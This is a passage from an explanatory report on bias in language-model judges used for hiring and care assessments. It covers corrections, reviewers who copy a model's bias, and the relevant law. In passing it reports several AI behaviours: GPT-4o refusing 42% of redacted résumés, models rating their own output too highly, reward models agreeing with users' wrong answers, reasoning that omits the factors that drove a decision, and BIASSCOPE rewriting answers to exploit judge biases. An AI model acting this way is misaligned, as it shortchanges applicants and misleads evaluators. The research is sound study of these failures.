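Targeting helped the over-50s a little but made the average across age groups worse, because the total number of ratings was fixed. On offensiveness, that trade-off looks bad unless the council cares mainly about older people, as it would with home care. The targeted audit of politeness also had an average of only 12 ratings from over-50s, too few for Arawjo's software, which requires at least 15 to report a result. Still, both audits did far better on offensiveness than GPT-5.2 alone, whose intervals contained the true group average 12% of the time, or 13% when the prompt told it to answer as a member of the group.

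A correction can also go wrong if the council reuses it. Epidemiologists have long adjusted for imperfect medical tests with a formula that uses the test's error rates. Applied to a judge, it needs the share of good answers the judge approves, $q_1$, and the share of bad answers it rejects, $q_0$:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This again gives 60% for the council's audit. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With a poor judge, a small mistake in the error rates therefore becomes a large mistake in the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected estimate can be more precise than human evaluation alone, but only if the judge is accurate enough.

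Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for a Qwen model and 0.09 for a Gemma model. Sharing the error rates in that subject produced a confident estimate that wrongly ranked the better model as worse. A council comparing two suppliers would therefore need to audit summaries from both, and to audit again when either updates its model.

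The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated researchers who tested for differences between groups using a judge's raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a false difference was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge's scores contain little random noise, so a small systematic error looks statistically significant. In one demonstration, researchers who combined several judges, kept separate data for validation and had two people check a sample would still have published a false finding.

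The council should also decide in advance how many cases to audit. If it checks the result after every few cases and stops when the estimate looks precise, an ordinary margin of error is no longer reliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method whose margins of error remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

### Telling the judge to be fair

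The easiest way to change a judge model is to add an instruction to ignore race, sex and other personal characteristics. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple hiring tests, the gap in interview rates between groups was close to zero. They then kept the instructions but added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

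The gaps were hard to predict. Given one company's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasons first removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added the 10% limit. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its stated reasoning never mentioned either.

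Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* that an instruction was equally ineffective in Japanese, with five models including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Women's names raised scores by 0.16 on a ten-point scale without the instruction and by 0.14 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They tried only one wording, so a better one may exist. But an instruction that works in a test may fail when the employer changes another part of the prompt, so the council should test any instruction with the full prompt and real files.

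### Removing clues to identity

Hoffstedde and colleagues also replaced each name with a placeholder, and nearly all of the gender gap disappeared. This was expected, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name and became identical without it. The result confirms that the models had responded to the name, but it doesn't show that removing names would be enough to eliminate the gap in real applications. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

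Real files contain many other clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular ethnic groups and sexes in Singapore. All 18 models could identify both ethnicity and sex, with accuracy scores above 0.9 out of 1. They also tended to favour the details associated with Chinese and white men, and asking them for reasons sometimes widened the gaps. The added details were deliberately stereotyped, such as building PCs for men and baking for women, so most real résumés would give weaker clues.

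The wording of an application also matters. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, wrote male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same jobs, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, none of them recent, estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

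In a smaller test, the researchers varied the names and the descriptions separately. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, but the male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. In those four, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, so removing them would have left the rest. The exact split depends on how strongly gendered the researchers made the descriptions.

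In the Singapore experiment, models relied on hobbies and activities to infer sex, and singing in a choir might similarly lead a model to guess that Joan is a woman. If the council redacted every such clue, the program could treat Joan and Peter alike, but only by deleting their choir singing, which both of them most wanted the officer to know about.

Karvonen and Marks avoid this by editing the model's internal activity and leaving the text alone. They run the model on example texts about two groups, such as men and women, and average its internal activity for each. The difference between the averages gives a direction, $u$, along which the model distinguishes the groups. They then shift the activity for every new text, $v$, to the midpoint between the groups, $b$:

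$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If men's files average 4 along this direction and women's average 2, the edit sets every file's value to 3. It doesn't change anything at right angles to that direction, which could include information about the choir.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked even when the clue to race was a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using other material. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, so a council renting a commercial model can't use it. It removes only the distinctions someone has chosen, here those between Black and white people and between men and women. A patient's sex sometimes matters medically,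 so removing that distinction could make some care evaluations worse.

### Rubrics and panels of judges

A detailed rubric can make a judge stricter without changing which faults it penalises most. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted 11 kinds of fault in answers to 50 questions, such as padding or an irrelevant appeal to authority. A detailed rubric generally produced lower scores than a bare request for a score, but the gap between clean answers and those with each fault stayed about the same. Even with the rubric, GPT-4o took only a third of a point off padded answers, but about five points off answers with an irrelevant appeal to authority.

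A rubric also didn't stop a model from overrating its own work. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on programming students' answers. Three researchers and o1 then scored the feedback on a rubric of five criteria, including whether it identified a flaw and avoided giving away the answer. The researchers also thought o1's feedback was better than the assistants' on average, so some preference for it was justified, but o1 gave its own feedback higher scores than the researchers did.

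Rubrics are more promising when they replace a value question with a factual one. If the question is "Is this a good summary?", the judge has to decide how much each thing matters. "Does it mention what the applicant said was the worst part?" can have a checkable answer, and models often check answers about as reliably as people. A rubric can also fix how much each person or criterion counts, as in the travel-planning experiment, but somebody still has to justify the weights, and the rubric can't cover concerns that nobody included.

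Adding more judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging five judges' scores reduces the variance by 32%, and adding more judges could never reduce it by more than 40%. If all the judges score summaries that mention hobbies half a point too low, averaging doesn't correct that error. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* cites two studies in which different models' errors were often highly correlated, which fits the Indian-language results described earlier.

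Training a judge on the ratings of the people affected addresses the value gap more directly. The small judge trained on participants' ratings of deliberation summaries did much better than general models, though it was tested on the same ten questions it was trained on. A council that did this would need separate sets of ratings to train the judge and to audit it. If the council used the same ratings for both, the judge would appear more accurate than it is, and any correction based on those ratings would be too small.

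### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Most remedies target known biases. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, built a system that looks for new ones. It starts with pairs of a better and a worse answer and a list of seven known biases. A second language model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answers to exploit one of these biases, for example by making them longer. When the judge model wrongly prefers a rewritten answer, the system prompts it for a more detailed explanation of its choice. The teacher uses these explanations to propose new biases, then merges duplicates.

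The system then tests each proposed bias on a separate set of pairs with objectively correct verdicts. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers to exploit the bias, and if the judge makes more errors than before, the system adds the bias to its list and repeats the process. In four rounds, it found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. Examples include a preference for novel information and for answers that exactly match the source's wording. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

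Some of these biases may be chance findings, because the researchers counted any increase in errors, however small, as confirmation. Length explains much of the effect but apparently not all. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers to their original length, errors were still about two points higher than with the originals. They also built a harder benchmark from the rewritten answers, on which GPT-4o chose wrongly 74.7% of the time. That figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because they kept only pairs that another model had got wrong twice.

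The system needs a correct answer to detect an error, so it can't find a bias where people disagree about what is better. If a judge always preferred summaries that left out the choir, the system couldn't detect this fault unless applicants had already labelled those summaries as worse.

### Changing the training data

Lai and colleagues also used the biases to train better judges. In UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference pairs, they had the teacher rewrite the worse answers to exploit the biases it had found. A model trained on these pairs should learn, for example, that a longer answer isn't always better. The table shows the error rates of two models on RewardBench, a test of choosing between answers.

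| Model and test | No extra training | Ordinary pairs | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, overall | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B, safety | 13.6% | 22.9% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, overall | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 13.5% | 17.8% | 15.4% |

Training on the rewritten pairs worked clearly better than training on the ordinary ones, which made both models worse. But compared with no extra training, the rewritten pairs raised the overall score by only about one point. Both models also made more errors on safety, which a developer looking only at the overall score would have missed.

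The pairs worked by contrasting the feature the researchers wanted the model to stop rewarding. The same principle might apply to values, since pairs written to disagree about immigration strongly changed a small model's stance on it. For care summaries, a developer could pair two true summaries of equal length, one mentioning the choir and the other mentioning another diagnosis, and ask applicants to choose between them. The number of pairs needed is a serious obstacle, since offsetting a starting model's leanings took roughly 100,000, though a narrower aim might need fewer.

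Filtering the examples that a model imitates has less support. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either 50 clean answers or 50 answers with planted faults. GPT-4o gave the model trained on clean answers a higher score (8.86 against 8.46), but JudgeLM, a model trained for judging, scored the one trained on faulty answers slightly higher (8.57 against 8.51). When the researchers mixed each set with 1,000 ordinary examples, both judges gave slightly higher scores to the model trained on the faulty set. Fifty examples are too few to settle the question, but the judges' conflicting scores for the unmixed sets show that a developer can't rely on one model judge to tell whether filtering has worked.

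Rebalancing the pretraining text can have larger effects, as the comparison of Wikipedia with Grokipedia showed, but those effects are hard to predict. Leaving out Reddit, for example, reduced gender bias but had mixed effects on racial bias. Neither experiment measured whether a model's evaluations came closer to those of the people affected. Only a developer could change the pretraining text in this way.

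### Repairing a reward model after training

Developers can also repair a reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, tested such a repair on five reward models. To find the direction for length, for instance, they had each model read short and long correct answers to the same questions. They averaged its final internal activity for each kind and took the difference. If $p$ is that direction and $h$ is the activity for a new answer, the repaired activity is

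$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This resembles the edit that removed race and sex from hiring decisions, but it sets the position along the direction to zero instead of to a midpoint. The reward model then scores the answer using what remains.

| Bias | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Correlation of 0.61 between length and score in the oldest model | 0.07 |
| Hedged wording | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged | Smaller in all five models |
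| Order of options | Choices varied by 2% to 28% with position | Smaller in three models |
| Agreeing with the user | Models accepted a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, even when they could identify the right one | No reduction without a loss elsewhere |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations with score, averaging about 0.1 and reaching 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles | Too complex for this method |

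Correcting for length can also go too far. Developers had trained the newer reward models not to favour long answers, and some now preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The repair reduced this bias towards short answers too. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, the repair raised their average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The side effects were mostly small. Average accuracy on a general test fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the repairs for length or position, and didn't change after the repair for hedging. But the strength of the repair has to suit the model. A related repair, meant to make models reward confidence only when an answer was right, raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but, at the same strength, lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

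The preference for agreeing with users was harder to remove because users are often right, and a reward model should then prefer an answer that agrees with them. When Fein and colleagues weakened the preference for agreeing with wrong suggestions, they also weakened the preference for agreeing with correct ones or caused other losses. A preference for the style of particular models is similarly hard to separate from the content of an answer. This matters for job applicants because hiring software has favoured CVs written by AI.

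All of these tests used questions with correct answers, so they don't show whether the repair could change how much a reward model values a mention of Joan's choir. A developer could try it with pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they mention the choir. If the model treats such details much as it treats length, the repair might work. But the value of a detail probably should depend on the rest of the file, because losing a choir matters more to someone who is housebound than to someone who sees friends every day. If it does, removing one direction would be too crude.

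## Can human review, consultation and law give affected people a say?

Developers and auditors make the corrections described so far, and Joan has no part in them unless somebody asks her to rate a summary. Organisations that use models to judge people usually also have a person check the output before it affects anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that European data-protection law and the EU's AI Act both rely on such a reviewer. This safeguard works only if reviewers notice bad judgements and change them.

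### Reviewers who copy the bias

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington experiment with 528 Americans recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

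Participants did this once without help, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations and based the moderate bias on how three real embedding models had ranked such résumés. Under severe bias, every recommended candidate came from the same group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations that favoured white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
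|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the others | 0% | 9% |

Without AI recommendations, participants showed no racial preference. When the recommendations were biased, participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and severe bias for the most part. Distrusting the recommendations did little to prevent this. Even people who called them poor were 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only candidates who weren't white. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

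The four qualified candidates were equally good, so the experiment shows that people let a biased system break ties, but not that they would pass over a clearly better candidate on its advice. Participants also saw each kind of bias only once, and nobody can tell from one shortlist that a system favours white men. An officer reading Joan's summary has the same problem, because "copes" looks suspicious only when compared with many summaries of men's files.

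### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Professionals followed the AI much less in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, each participant saw 12 pairs of real people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend money to. Participants' pay depended on how well a person they chose had done in an earlier task, either adding up numbers or deciding how much of a loan to repay.

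Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality, or a "fair" one, which did not. Both AIs were small statistical models, not language models. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how closely participants followed the grades. Even when one candidate's grade was two steps higher, participants chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Yet this modest influence could reverse the gender bias. Participants deciding alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, partly because German participants preferred Germans and Italian participants preferred Italians. In follow-up interviews, participants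 said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

Reviewers did better in a Danish study of real recruitment, where they could look for candidates the AI had missed. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by the job portal Jobindex between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 people from a CV database, and a recruiter could check the list or skip it and search by hand. The search results hid names, photographs and gender.

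Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top suggestions and 0.81 for people recruiters contacted after skipping the list. When recruiters checked the list and then searched, it was 0.85. Most of that improvement came from the later searches, where the ratio was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for people chosen from the AI's list.

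Recruiters decided when to check the AI's list, often based on the sector or how hard the vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the type of job. The ratios also compare women and men across all the available CVs, rather than only those with equal qualifications. The gap between the AI's list and the people contacted from it is better evidence that reviewers corrected something, because both figures concern the AI's suggestions. Those recruiters viewed an average of about 106 CVs per vacancy, but an officer who sees only a paragraph about each applicant has no comparable way to find what the model left out.

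Reviewers also do better when a question has an answer they can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help with debt cases that the defendant had not contested. Reviewers' accuracy in checking the last payment date against the legal time limit rose from 78% to 87%, though they still had a slight tendency to accept the AI's mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had extracted from company reports. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Restoring the choir to Joan's summary would also take extra work, because the officer would have to open and read her file.

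A council can't tell how much a model influences its reviewers from how often they agree with it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and a laboratory study in which advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. The judges in the trial could have made many of the same decisions without the tool. To measure influence, the council could have officers rank some applicants from the full files, then check which rankings change after the officers read the model's summaries.

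The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists several mistaken assumptions about reviewers, including that they know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions. Even a reviewer who meets all three conditions judges on Joan's behalf, so she has no say unless somebody asks her.

### Asking people before the model judges

Stakeholders can influence an evaluation earlier, by helping to write its criteria. The patients in Devon did this by explaining what a medical summary should contain. Kaya and Bogers chose their fairness measure to match what job seekers, recruiters and employers had said in interviews. But a model may not follow the criteria it is given, as the Devon study found, so a council would have to check the summaries against the criteria applicants had agreed.

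Who takes part matters as much as what they are asked. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) observes that public hearings favour people with time and confidence. Citizens' assemblies reduce this bias by recruiting a cross-section of the public, but usually have only 50 to 200 members. A council could instead draw a random sample of past applicants and visit those who can't leave home. It would also need to write clearly. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an EU-funded project which found that 92% to 96% of sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as older people, migrants and people with intellectual disabilities.

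Members of the public can also draft general principles for a model. In 2023, Anthropic ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution" and trained a small model to follow it. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was about as capable. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models, compared their views with its written rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules.

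In both projects, the company decided which public suggestions to adopt. The participants were also members of the general public, and a rule that most of them support can be too general to settle a particular evaluation. For example, "Be fair to older people" doesn't specify whether a model should mention a choir.

A model can also help a group agree on a statement. Sharoff describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that reads each member's opinion, drafts a group statement and revises it after criticism. In tests with 5,734 people in the UK in 2023, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. The revised statements mentioned minority objections, but opinion still tended to shift towards the majority. The majority may have had better arguments, or the process may have put pressure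 on the minority. Sharoff also cites a German survey of 1,850 people, in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run part of it.

### Choosing which opinions to show

Since model-written summaries tend to lose minority views, an organiser may prefer to show officials a few of the participants' own statements. But choosing the statements with the most approvals can leave out a large minority completely. Suppose 1,000 home-care users vote on a list of statements and the report has room for ten. Seven hundred people approve all fifteen statements about washing, falls and medicines. Another 120 approve only "Getting out to see people matters most to me", and the other 180 have scattered views. The first group's statements will fill all ten places.

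*Justified representation*, a condition from the theory of voting, rules this out. With $n$ participants and $k$ places, any group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves a statement that the organiser chooses. Here $n/k$ is 100, so at least one of the 120 people must approve a chosen statement.

A simple procedure always satisfies the condition. The organiser chooses the statement with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats this with the remaining people as long as at least 100 of them approve the same statement. Each choice sets aside at least 100 of the 1,000 people, so ten places are always enough. When the procedure stops, no 100 of the remaining people approve the same statement, so every group the condition protects includes someone who approves a chosen statement. In the example, the first choice covers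 the 700 and the second covers the 120. The organiser can then fill the other eight places with any statements.

The guarantee is limited because a single popular statement can satisfy it. If all 1,000 people also approved "Carers should arrive on time", the other nine statements could all be ones that none of the 120 approve. A stricter version, *balanced* justified representation, assigns about 100 people to each chosen statement, so one popular statement can't represent everybody. Among any 100 people who all approve the same statement, at least one must be assigned to a statement that person approves.

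*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several ways of choosing statements. It uses data from the platform Remesh, where groups of 105 to 307 Americans answered six questions about protests. Each participant wrote an opinion and voted on a few others, and a model predicted the missing votes. The main measure is the share of people who approved none of the chosen statements.

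No method was best on every measure. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most approved statements left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. *Bridging*, which favours statements with support across political groups, did better, but it requires data on each person's politics. The methods based on justified representation reduced the number of unrepresented people most when only a few statements could be chosen. For two or three statements, the best method was usually the researchers' own, which combines the balanced version with a rule against near-duplicates. When more statements could be chosen, choosing ones as different as possible from each other sometimes worked better than the ordinary and balanced versions.

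The methods based on proportional representation found statements with about as much support across political groups as those chosen by popularity, so proportionality did not require more divisive statements. A model that predicts votes could introduce its own bias, but the results also held on data from an online UK citizens' assembly in which people had cast all the votes themselves.

All these methods count approvals, so they don't measure how strongly people feel. Ten people with a rare but serious concern get no protection when the threshold is 100. The methods can't select a view that nobody has written down, and people who never took part don't count towards any group. The guarantee also applies only to the report, so an official can read the statement about getting out to see people and give it no weight.

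### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, marking students' work and deciding who is eligible for essential public services. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. As of December 2026, most of the duties described here are still a year away. The wait is longer for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The whole Act is expected to apply by 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026).

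Article 10 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Checking for ethnic bias often requires data on people's ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. The amendment widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 14 requires suppliers to design systems so that people can oversee them, and to help those people stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. Awareness may not be enough, since the warning in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment was ineffective.

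Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess how it could affect people's rights, and Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them. But the Act does not require public bodies to consult those people about the criteria. A summariser might be exempt from the high-risk rules, because Article 6 excludes some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so whether it applies to care summaries would depend on what the summaries evaluate.

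Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that have serious effects on people and are based solely on automated processing. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. But if an officer makes the final ranking, the decision may no longer count as solely automated. Adding a reviewer could then remove applicants' right to contest it, even if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the model. The EU's highest court limited this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

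The GDPR also comes closer than the AI Act to requiring consultation. Under Article 35, an organisation must assess the possible harm before it uses personal data in risky ways, and must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". That gives the organisation considerable room to decide that consultation isn't appropriate.

### Hiring rules in the United States and the Workday case

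US federal law bans hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group without a good business reason, even when nobody intended it. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give these unintentional cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) noted the same month that few laws require anyone to look for the problem in advance. One exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race every year, to publish a summary and to notify applicants. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell people when they use it.

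The leading court case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its hiring software had rejected him. He claims that the software discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which means a software supplier may be liable as well as the employer. In May 2025, the judge let Mobley seek out other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

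The table shows what each set of rules offers.

| Rules | Check for unequal treatment | Right to contest | Consultation with affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers examine training data for bias | Explanation and complaint to a regulator, but no appeal against the decision | Not required |
| GDPR | No specific test | Yes, for many solely automated decisions | "Where appropriate", before risky uses |
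| US federal discrimination law | Courts can compare groups' outcomes | Through a complaint or lawsuit | Not required |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly audit by sex and race | None | Not required |
| Illinois | Bans discrimination, but requires no audit | Through a discrimination complaint | Not required |

All of these rules could miss a value gap that affects everyone equally, which a swap test also misses. Applicants who can contest a decision also need to know what the officer read, but Joan may never see her summary.

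Older laws about particular services can do more. In England, where the EU rules don't bind councils, the Care Act 2014 requires a council that assesses someone's needs to involve that person and to consider what they want to achieve in day-to-day life. If Joan says she wants to sing with other people again, the council has to take that into account. If a language model's summary of her case file leaves this out, a council that relies on the summary risks ignoring something the Act required it to ask about.
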